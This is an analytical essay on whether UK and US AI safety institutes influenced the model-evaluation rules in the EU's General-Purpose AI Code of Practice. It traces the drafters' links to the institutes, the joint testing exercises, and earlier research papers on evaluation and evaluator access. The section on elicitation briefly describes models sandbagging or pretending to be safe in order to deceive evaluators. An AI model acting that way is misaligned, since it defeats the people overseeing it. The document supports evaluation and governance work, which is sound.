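# Did UK and US institute practice shape the evaluation rules in the EU's general-purpose AI code?

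## The code, the institutes and what would count as influence

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform a wide range of tasks and are used in products such as ChatGPT. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only the most capable models. A developer that signs the chapter agrees to evaluate such a model before putting it on the market, to bring in outside evaluators in some circumstances, and to give them adequate access.

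While the experts were writing the code, government institutes in the UK and the US were doing similar work. They had negotiated access to developers' models, tested some of them before release and published their methods. The code's rules resemble that work in several places. The institutes may have shaped the rules, as people who notice the resemblance tend to assume, but the two sets of documents could also be alike for other reasons.

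### What the code is and whom it binds

The AI Act is binding EU law and has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its Article 55 puts extra duties, including model evaluation, on developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The article's second paragraph lets these developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a European harmonised standard exists (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

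The duties are compulsory, and the code is one optional way of meeting them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is adequate, and signatories can expect a lighter administrative burden than developers who prove compliance some other way. Signatories don't get immunity, because Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, state among the chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expects developers who don't use the code to face closer scrutiny, which would make it the normal route for most.

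The number of companies the chapter covers is a little unclear. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing effort. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its drafters say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that the threshold could soon take in hundreds of models. Prović put the number of models at roughly 33 in July 2025. By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

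For the first year, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything in the code as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations with fines. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission insists that the code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, and the chapter's commitments cite the articles and recitals behind them. The drafters had to present the code as derived from the Act whatever other sources they had read, so a citation to Article 55 at the head of a commitment does not show where the detail underneath came from.

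### Who held the pen, and when

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions. It then divided the participants into four working groups. These covered transparency and copyright, identification and assessment of systemic risk, technical mitigation, and governance (Lacourt, 2024, *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The last three groups produced the Safety and Security chapter.

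The AI Office selected independent chairs and vice-chairs for each group from experts who had applied. In its call for participants, the European Commission described their job as "synthesising submissions", but they also wrote the drafts. Nine of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs worked on the chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, where evaluation fits best, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio chaired technical mitigation with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar, and Marietje Schaake chaired governance with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Some of the nine had professional ties to the UK institute.

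| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary | – |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 45 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 35 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 82 |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | 121 |

The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) reported nearly 1,000 attendees and forecast a final text in April 2025. The experts missed that date by about three months. The early rounds were quick. The Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave participants until 28 November to comment, the chairs received 354 written submissions, and the second draft came out three weeks after the deadline. The Commission reports more than 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops over the whole process.

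Access to the drafters varied. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 account of the process, adds that the AI Office invited public bodies "from all over the world working on risk assessment and mitigation" to attend as observers. That description fits the UK and US institutes very well, though the account doesn't name any observers.

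### The two institutes

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the end of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and built it from the existing Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government's founding paper, gave it three functions, which were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and exchange information with governments, companies and researchers. According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a new name, the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that this better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks.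 The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. It still has no rules to enforce, as the code's drafters noted in their published statement while urging the Commission to copy the way it recruits.

The US AI Safety Institute also dates from November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce that has no power to regulate AI developers. In June 2025 the US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, credits both the US and UK institutes with partnerships that secured access to the leading companies' models, and argues that both have narrowed their work to security since they were renamed. CAISI's stated mission, which Prović quotes, now includes a duty to "guard against burdensome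 and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". A body with that duty would be an unlikely influence on an EU code, but the code's first three drafts predate the renaming.

The two institutes were close from the start. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that they would work "in lockstep". A method found at both is therefore roughly one piece of evidence about the code's sources, rather than two. Both institutes and the AI Office also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in November 2024.

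### Three explanations of the resemblance

There are three candidate explanations:

- The drafters took provisions, or the specific form of provisions, from methods that the institutes had published or practised (transfer).
- The institutes and the drafters drew on the same small community of evaluation experts, who would have given both of them similar advice.
- The AI Act set the subjects the chapter had to cover, and the developers' existing safety policies and testing habits filled in most of the content.

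Two of the explanations, shared experts and the Act combined with company practice, are forms of parallel development, in which the code and the institutes look alike because each drew on something older. These two explanations and influence from the institutes can all be true at once. A single measure could exist because of Article 55, use the companies' vocabulary and take one unusual clause from an institute, so it makes more sense to ask about each provision than about the whole chapter.

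Parallel development deserves serious consideration. Prović finds that the main international texts on advanced AI had already converged on risk management, model evaluation, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny, and argues that the code builds directly on that consensus. Prović works at the AI Office, so this view is informed but hardly detached. The texts include the G7's Hiroshima Process, the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, British guidance on "emerging processes" for AI safety, and an American risk management framework. The last two are government documents from the same countries as the institutes, but both appeared before the institutes existed, so a phrase in the code could have a British or American origin without coming from an institute.

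### Five tests of influence

The clearest evidence of influence would be a named source. Legal texts seldom name the texts they are modelled on, but this chapter does occasionally refer to outside sources. On security, for example, Samwald and colleagues refer signatories to a report on securing model weights from RAND, an American research organisation. In the measure on identifying risks, they also mention the International Network of AI Safety Institutes as an example of a body whose information signatories should take into account if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose. The drafters clearly had the institutes in mind, but mentioning them as a source of information about risks doesn't show that the rules on evaluating models came from them.

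Without a citation, one can look for a distinctive detail that is unlikely to appear in both texts unless one drew on the other. The shared call for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) doesn't qualify, because everyone in the field calls for it. Unusual numbers and definitions are better evidence. For example, the chapter requires a signatory's report to the AI Office to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an institute's guide had asked for five random samples a few months earlier, the match would be hard to explain as chance.

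The institute's document must also predate the first draft containing the provision, which may be much earlier than July 2025. An institute paper from January 2025 can't be the published source of a sentence that was already in the draft of 14 November 2024. The influence might even have run the other way, since the drafts were public and institute staff could read them. If a provision first appears in the final text, anything the institutes published up to early July 2025 is a possible source. This test is limited because institutes used some methods before writing them up, so drafters could have learned of a method by word of mouth before the document was published.

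Influence by word of mouth would have needed a channel to the drafters. Observers at the plenary, written submissions or a drafter who had worked with an institute could have provided one. The developers' workshops are a less obvious possibility. A company whose model an institute had just tested could have described the arrangement to the chairs there, and in the written record the institute's practice would then be indistinguishable from the company's own.

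The last test is whether a detail shared by the code and an institute's practice could have come from an earlier source. If a developer's safety policy or an academic paper from 2023 contains the same detail, the match is much weaker evidence of influence. This test is the hardest of the five to pass with confidence, because a search can miss an earlier source.

The date and channel tests are mainly useful for ruling provisions out. A provision that fails either is a poor candidate for transfer, but passing both is weak evidence, because the institutes published their methods online and the drafters were specialists who would have read them. Strong evidence of transfer has to come from a named source, or from a distinctive match with no common earlier source.

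### Why a generic match is weak evidence

Some invented numbers make the point about generic matches clearer. Suppose the code and an institute both recommend testing a model with red teams. What matters is how probable that match is under each explanation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(match | transfer) / P(match | parallel development)

Suppose the match has a 60% chance of appearing if the drafters borrowed from the institutes, and a 50% chance if both sides drew on older sources. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so the match is only weak evidence of borrowing. Someone who began with even odds would move from 50% to about 55%.

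A match on a peculiar detail might have a 30% chance under transfer and a 3% chance under parallel development. The 30% is lower than the figure for the generic match, because drafters who borrow don't borrow everything, but the ratio is 10, which raises a 50% probability of transfer to about 91%. An earlier common source weakens this evidence by making the match more likely under parallel development. If the same detail appeared in a company policy from 2023, the 3% might become 25%, and the ratio would drop back to 1.2.

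A long table of generic resemblances may provide little more evidence than its first row. Ten weak matches at 1.2 each would multiply to about 6.2, or 86% from even odds, if they were independent, but they almost certainly aren't. Red-teaming, benchmarks, expert baselines and outside testers all circulated together in the same papers and company policies, so two documents that share one of these items will probably share the others, whoever wrote them.

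By the same arithmetic, a missing citation is only weak evidence against transfer. If the drafters would have named an institute as their source 20% of the time under transfer and 2% of the time otherwise, the likelihood ratio for finding no such name is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82. That counts against transfer about as much as one generic match counts in its favour.

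## The case that institute practice carried over into the code

The first evidence that institute practice carried over is that one of the three experts in charge of the evaluation rules had helped set up evaluation work at the UK institute about a year earlier. During the drafting, the AI Office was also comparing test methods with the UK and US institutes through the International Network. In 2024, few people outside the developers had tested a powerful model before its release, so drafters who wanted workable rules had good reason to draw on the institutes' experience.

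This version of the argument is reconstructed from official biographies, announcements and the code's own text. For it to hold, the institutes must have had know-how the drafters needed, and the drafters must have received it and used it. Most of the evidence concerns how the know-how could have reached the drafters.

### Former institute staff among the drafters

Alexander Zacherl has the most relevant background. According to biographies of the chairs and vice-chairs that the European Commission (2024) published on 30 September 2024, the day of the kick-off plenary, he helped build the UK institute's technical research team and its autonomous systems evaluations team "at the inception" of the institute. He became a vice-chair of group 2, "Risk identification and assessment, including evaluations", which covered much the same subject as his earlier work.

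The Commission gave no dates for his time at the institute, but it was recent, since the institute opened in November 2023 and he was working as an independent systems designer by the plenary. Before joining the institute, he worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on simulations for research into how several learning agents interact. He therefore brought the group experience from an AI developer as well as from the institute, and it's hard to separate the two in the final text.

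Nitarshan Rajkumar was more involved in founding the institute than in its testing. He co-founded it while he was senior policy adviser to the UK technology secretary. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (5 August 2024) quotes his announcement that he was leaving government after two years creating the institute, the AI Safety Summit and a national computing resource for AI research. The AI Office had opened its call for participants in the code on 30 July and kept it open until 25 August, and Rajkumar was a vice-chair eight weeks after his announcement.

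He served in group 3, on technical mitigation, so he is a less direct link between the institute and the evaluation rules than Zacherl. As a policy adviser who helped create the institute, he may well have known how it negotiated access to companies' models, which would help anyone writing rules on outside evaluators. There is less reason to think he knew how its staff ran tests.

The division into groups may not have mattered much by the end. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web copy of the final text, reproduces a statement in which all nine chairs and vice-chairs present the chapter as their joint work. Some of the groups' subjects also overlap. For example, Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to evaluate how well their safety mitigations withstand jailbreaks and other attacks, which concerns mitigation as much as evaluation.

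Two more members of group 3 had a working relationship with the UK institute (UK AISI). Yoshua Bengio chaired the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research review backed by 30 countries, and Daniel Privitera was its lead writer. UK AISI provided the secretariat. Privitera was still lead writer when the Commission announced the chairs, so this contact was current when the drafting began. This shows that they knew people at the institute, but not that they learned its test methods, because the report surveys what scientists know about AI risk and a secretariat's work is largely organisational.

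That makes four of the nine with some tie to the UK institute, though only Zacherl's involved building evaluation teams. The British post in Markus Anderljung's biography was a secondment to the Cabinet Office, not the institute, so he isn't among the four. None of the nine biographies mentions work for the US institute. So to the extent that the transfer view depends on former staff, it is a claim about British influence.

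### The AI Office's contacts with the institutes

The AI Office also had its own contacts with the institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed the European Commission among its ten founding members in a mission statement of 21 November 2024, a week after the first draft of the code.

At the Network's first meeting, in San Francisco, one of the three tracks dealt with reaching a joint understanding of how to evaluate models, and another produced a joint statement on risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the AI Office coordinated this statement with the UK, so staff in Brussels and London were working on a shared technical text while the code's drafters were producing their first two drafts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024)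 opens by treating "frontier AI systems", "dual-use foundation models" and "general-purpose AI models", roughly the British, American and EU terms, as names for the same class of technology. This mix of terms also suggests that the text was a joint effort.

The statement sets out six aspects of a sound risk assessment: actionable insights, transparency, comprehensive scope, multistakeholder involvement, iterative processes and reproducibility. Appendix 3.1 of the code also requires reproducibility in model evaluations, along with internal and external validity. Reproducibility is a poor example of transfer, even though the AI Office and the UK institute had agreed on it before the code was final. It is standard in any experimental science, and since the AI Office helped to lead the work on the statement, the idea could as easily have come from the EU side.

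The Network's members also tested models together. They ran three exercises whose results appeared during the drafting or just after it.

| Results | Stage of the code | What the members tested | Who led | The AI Office's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 20 November 2024 | Six days after the first draft | Llama-3.1 405B | US, UK and Singapore | Not named among the testers |
| Paris, 11–12 February 2025 | Between the second and third drafts | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Singapore, Japan and the UK | Input and analysis |
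| Vancouver, 17 July 2025 | One week after the final text | AI agents, on cybersecurity and on data leaks and fraud | UK, Singapore and Japan | One of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests |

The first exercise shows what members could learn from one another. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. They used the same general prompting method, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long the model's answers could be. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

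Prompting made a larger difference on a reading test. The model scored 82.7 with prompts the US team had spent extra time on, and 73.3 with the UK team's basic instructions. An evaluator who relied only on the lower score would have underestimated the model.

Appendix 3.4 of the code addresses this kind of error. It requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". An AI Office official who had sat through the discussion of the pilot would have seen the point of this clause, but so would almost anyone who had run a benchmark at a company or a university. The resemblance is therefore little evidence of where the clause came from.

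The AI Office's role grew with each exercise. For the Paris results, the UK ran two sets of cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large using Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. It gave the model ten attempts at each task and limited each run to 100 messages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits the European Commission, along with Australia, the US and Singapore, with input and analysis. Members examined the records of the runs in Inspect, so Commission staff had at least a chance to see in detail how the UK institute worked a month before the third draft.

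The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office was running tests itself by the third exercise. The report was published on 17 July 2025, too late to have influenced the code, but the testing must have come earlier and probably overlapped with the last months of drafting. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names the UK, Singapore and Japan as the exercise's leaders, and UK AISI's published list of participants doesn't include the US.

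These exercises are weaker evidence for transfer than they look, partly because the code was drafted by independent chairs and vice-chairs rather than AI Office staff. Anything the staff learned had to reach the chairs and vice-chairs first. That could easily have happened, since the AI Office had appointed them, and in the joint statement that Zacherl reproduces they mention raising their views with it directly and seeing its staff at work. But there is no public evidence of a lesson about testing passing from the exercises through the staff and the chairs into the code.

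The choice of models is a bigger limitation. For the first two exercises, the members used open-weight models, which anyone can download without asking the developer for permission. Staff could learn how to prompt a model, score its answers and check the results, but not how much time a developer will give outsiders before a release or whether it will hand over a version without safety refusals. If the code's rules on access came from the institutes, they probably came through former staff or through what the institutes had published about testing unreleased models.

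The bilateral channel between the EU and the US was even more limited. After a meeting of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council in Leuven, Science|Business reported that the AI Office and the US institute would work together on tools to evaluate AI models. But when the two bodies began a technical dialogue in Washington on 11 July 2024, the topics listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) were watermarking and the authentication of synthetic content, government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, with weather modelling as the main example. The directors of both bodies led the discussion, so they had met before the drafting began, but the meeting isn't evidence that they exchanged evaluation methods.

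### What the drafters wrote about the institutes

Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the evaluation group (group 2), was publicly recommending closer work with the UK institute while the code was still in draft. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy brief she wrote with seven others, sorts the tasks shared by the AI Office and the UK institute into four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. It suggests collaboration on developing standards and on international engagement, and communication about incidents and emerging risks. It adds that sensitive or exploratory work might be better kept separate.

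The brief covers evaluation mostly under coordination. The authors propose consistent evaluation metrics, clear policies on who is responsible for which evaluations, and regular meetings to interpret results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Ziosi was a researcher, dates the brief to 11 March 2025, the day the third draft came out. Rajkumar isn't an author of the brief, but the initiative's staff profile, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, describes him as a visiting fellow there and a vice-chair of the code.

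The brief is good evidence that a drafter of the evaluation rules wanted the EU and the UK to use compatible methods, which would have been a reason to write rules that fitted the UK institute's practice. But Thurnherr and colleagues present consistent metrics as something the AI Office and the UK institute could develop, and they ask officials and civil society to work out the details. If the drafters had already been copying the institute's methods into the code, one might expect the drafter who co-wrote the brief to treat some of that alignment as done. Thurnherr and colleagues also stress that the two bodies differ, since the AI Office is a regulator and the UK institute handles companies' proprietary information.

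In the final chapter, the drafters appear to name the institutes only once, and only collectively, in Measure 2.1, which describes how a signatory identifies its model's systemic risks. The signatory first lists risks the model could pose, taking into account general research, information about the model and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and "other initiatives, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. The signatory then analyses these risks to decide which are systemic.

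This gives the institutes a small, conditional role in choosing which risks to look for, but no role in the testing. The AI Office is a member of the Network, so it would partly be endorsing its own work. Measure 2.1 does allow the institutes' later findings to enter signatories' risk assessments. The Network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the Network had met in Seoul to continue its work on best practice in evaluation.

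The drafters are warmer when they advise copying the UK institute's recruitment. They knew a fair amount about how it hires, including its in-house head-hunters, its recruiting trips to California and the speed of its process. At least some of the nine plainly admired the institute and had inside knowledge of it. But this praise covers the institute's staffing, not its tests.

The introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a general account of the drafters' sources. They write that they continue to draw on the literature on AI governance, "international approaches", industry best practice, and the expertise of model providers and working group members. Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages codes of practice, so the drafters had a legal reason to look at the institutes'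 work. But "international approaches" could also cover the G7 and Seoul commitments, and the same sentence equally supports the view that the content came from company practice.

### Opportunity and use

A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still deny that the institutes shaped the evaluation rules. The contacts show that the drafters had the opportunity to use institute methods, but they would look the same if the drafters had taken every provision from company safety policies. Other sources also had channels to the drafters, such as the developers' workshops. The AI Office was also looking for experts in a small field from which the UK institute had been recruiting. A panel chosen purely for its expertise could easily have included someone from the institute, whatever ended up in the text.

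Channels therefore belong mostly in the prior odds of the formula from the previous section. They are a reason to take transfer seriously before comparing any texts, but they don't make a generic match distinctive. Suppose someone starts with odds of two to one in favour of transfer because of the channels, instead of even odds. A generic match with a ratio of 1.2 would then raise their probability of transfer from 67% to about 71%.

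Defenders of the transfer view have a decent reply, at least for Zacherl. The distinction between opportunity and use makes more sense for a document, which a drafter may not have read, than for a drafter's own recent work. Someone who has just helped build a team to evaluate autonomous AI systems will almost inevitably rely on that experience when writing rules for such evaluations. The tight timetable for the first draft would have encouraged this by leaving little time to develop rules from scratch.

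The reply seems right, and it makes it very likely that the evaluation rules drew partly on institute experience. It is harder to establish whether that experience changed them. Zacherl could have used what he knew from the institute without changing the code, if Samwald, Ziosi and the working group's participants would have written the same clause even if he had not been there. Anything he proposed also had to get past his co-chairs, the developers' objections and three more rounds of drafting.

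If institute practice reached the code through these channels, its traces should be clearest in the practical details of running an evaluation, such as how to draw out a model's full abilities or what a test team needs, because Zacherl and the joint exercises could have supplied those. The traces should be fainter in the rules on access, where Rajkumar's policy work is the more plausible route. They should also be mostly British. A clause that closely matched a US institute document, with no British counterpart, would have to have come from the published text or from a contact that isn't on the public record.

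## The case that both drew on the same experts

Researchers had published many of the ideas behind the code's evaluation rules before the institutes had much practice to copy. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) appeared in May 2023, six months before the UK institute opened. It explained how to test AI models for dangerous abilities and why outsiders should do some of the testing. Two of the paper's 21 authors later became lead drafters of the code, and two others took senior posts at the institutes. If the same small group shaped the thinking on both sides, the drafters had no need to borrow from the institutes.

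Experts in the field also largely agreed by then. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) cites a survey of experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 98% supported risk assessments before release, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. Almost any panel of experts the AI Office could have picked in 2024 would have wanted these things in the code. Parallel development could therefore easily explain generic matches between the code and institute practice. This explanation becomes more interesting when the earlier papers also contain the specifics.

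### What to test for, and how to bring it out

Shevlane and colleagues divided evaluation into two questions: whether a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and whether it has a propensity to do so. Measure 3.2 of the code keeps both and adds the model's effects and its "affordances" (roughly, the tools and other means available to it).

The list of abilities to look for is a closer match. Eight of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues described have a near counterpart in Appendix 1.3 of the code, which lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk. The eight are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, awareness of being tested, and self-proliferation. Only political strategy has no clear equivalent. Some of the wording is the same, including "long-horizon planning". It's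 hard to believe the two lists are unrelated, though the drafters could have found the same items in company safety policies, which had similar lists by 2024.

The paper contains the main idea behind elicitation (bringing out all that a model can do) and two of the methods. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to uncover hidden capabilities through prompt engineering (finding instructions that get better answers) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They cited GPT-3 as an example of what can be missed otherwise. It had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps could make it perform much better.

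Appendix 3.2, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, requires signatories to minimise the risk of missing abilities in this way, and includes fine-tuning and prompt engineering among its examples of how to do it. It also requires techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test. Shevlane and colleagues had written that researchers would "ultimately" need evaluations that could rule out a model's pretending to be safe. By 2025, the drafters had turned this into a weaker commitment, which only requires signatories to reduce the risk.

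Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, tested whether they could spread copies of themselves. In March 2024 METR published guidelines on elicitation, in which it asked evaluators to check whether a model's failures are real limits or have causes an engineer could fix. Appendix 3.4 of the code includes the same idea in its clause on software bugs and refusals that lower a model's score. The guidelines support the parallel development view less than the 2023 papers do, because the UK institute was already four months old when METR published them and its staff could have been learning the same lesson.

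### How far outsiders can see into a model

Appendix 3.4 of the code has a fairly technical list of what evaluators should receive where appropriate, including activations (the intermediate values a model computes as it processes an input), gradients (measures of how changing the model's parameters would affect its performance) and logits (the raw scores the model gives each possible next piece of text).

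All three were in a classification of model access that Bucknall and Trager published on 27 October 2023, about a week before the UK institute's launch. They had reviewed the research literature and interviewed AI researchers to find out what access people needed for their work, and they sorted the answers into five categories:

- sampling, which means sending a model prompts and collecting its outputs, with logits if possible
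- fine-tuning the model
- inspecting its internals, including activations and gradients
- modifying those internals
- receiving background information, such as details of the training data

They recommended that companies offer the access through a research interface, so outsiders could study a model without being able to copy or misuse it.

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) produced a similar list the following month in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. It had logits, activations, training data and the results of the developer's own tests, and it added versions of the model without safety mitigations. They said these versions would show testers what abilities the model had underneath its training to refuse, and what users could do if they got round the safeguards. Appendix 3.4 likewise gives evaluation teams access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, along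 with relevant training data and past evaluation results.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., January 2024) argued that auditors need to see inside the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's internals and fine-tune it, and "outside-the-box" access covers documentation, data and internal test results.

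Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, illustrates the difference between black-box and white-box access. An auditor might suspect that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can collect answers and look for bias, but finding none in the sample doesn't show that the model is unbiased. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal state represents a user's politics. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers based on the user's politics.

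Casper and colleagues also addressed the objection that deep access could leak a valuable model. They suggested that auditors could work remotely, through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters, or on the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors visit facilities. Measure 3.5 of the code, on monitoring models after release, offers both options. They also sent a comment on the same questions to NIST, the agency that houses the US institute, so they could have been a common source for the code and the institute. There is no evidence that anyone at the institute acted on the comment.

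The access clause may fit the research literature better than it fits what testers were doing. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information, voluntary outside audits of the leading private models had mostly been black-box. Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many of the evaluations of the time. Two years later, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) still described outside evaluators as often restricted to black-box access. A clause copied from existing tests would probably have covered only prompts, outputs and perhaps a version of the model without refusals. This one includes gradients, which look like something researchers wanted evaluators to have.

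There are two reasons for caution. The institutes may have had deeper access than anyone disclosed, and the code's qualifier "as appropriate" means that not every evaluator is guaranteed access to gradients. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. That vagueness is easier to explain if the drafters took the items from papers, which list the kinds of access a tester might want, rather than from an institute's working arrangements.

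### Independence, time and protection from retaliation

Anderljung and colleagues organised their paper around six requirements for outside scrutiny, abbreviated as ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. All six have a counterpart in the code. Three of these matches are weak evidence, because Article 56 of the AI Act already requires proportionality and any evaluation regime would include expertise and resources.

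The parallel with "searching attitude" is less obvious because the terms differ, but the purpose is the same. Anderljung and colleagues thought standard tests were too easy to game and would miss dangers nobody had foreseen, so they wanted testers to try to "break" models and "stretch" them to the limits of their abilities. Measure 3.2 requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours and the boundaries of a model's capabilities.

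The drafters adopted only part of the paper's position on independence. Anderljung and colleagues argued that a developer must give up some control over who the testers are, who pays them, what they examine, what access they get and what happens to the results. The code excludes evaluators who depend financially on the signatory, and it lets evaluators control the publication of their findings. But the signatory still appoints them and only has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

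The two texts differ most on how long evaluation should take. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested a minimum period before release, without giving a figure. Anderljung and colleagues called for at least six months of outside scrutiny for the leading models of 2023, which is how long GPT-4 had spent in evaluations before its release. The code treats 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is less than a sixth of the period in Markus Anderljung's paper, although he was a vice-chair of the code. He may have changed his mind, or the developers may have objected. Either way, a drafter's earlier paper is a poor guide to what he could get into the final text.

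The best match concerns retaliation. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of their models' sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning. They proposed a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, provided they followed the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbour to protect their accounts from suspension.

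Measure 3.5 has much the same structure. Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators who meet five conditions, including following the signatory's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues wrote specifically about models already released to the public, and the code's promise likewise appears in the measure on monitoring after release.

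The code's version is narrower, since it protects the evaluators a signatory has selected, while Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect public-interest researchers generally. They thought company-run access programmes favoured well-connected applicants, and suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profits authorise accounts instead. The code's drafters left the selection to the signatories but required them to publish their selection criteria.

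The idea of a safe harbour is older than either text. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended one a few months earlier, and Longpre and colleagues trace theirs to proposals for protecting people who study social media and to US Department of Justice guidance on good-faith security research. The institutes are an unlikely source, because a government body that tests a model under an agreement with its developer has little reason to worry that the developer will close its account.

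For that reason, the clause doesn't help to explain why the code resembles the institutes' work. But the drafters probably took this fairly specific provision from the research literature, which makes it more plausible that they did so elsewhere in the code. None of the nine chairs and vice-chairs wrote the paper, so the link here seems to be that the drafters read it, rather than that they helped to write it.

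### The overlapping authors

Four people who wrote these papers went on to help lead the drafting or to work for an institute. All four co-wrote the May 2023 paper.

| Author | Earlier papers | Role in drafting the code | Link to an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Shevlane and colleagues | Chair, technical mitigation | Chaired the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat the UK institute provided |
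| Markus Anderljung | Shevlane and colleagues; Anderljung and colleagues | Vice-chair, governance | None known |
| Paul Christiano | Shevlane and colleagues | None known | Head of AI safety at the US institute from April 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Shevlane and colleagues | None known | Chief technology officer of the UK institute |

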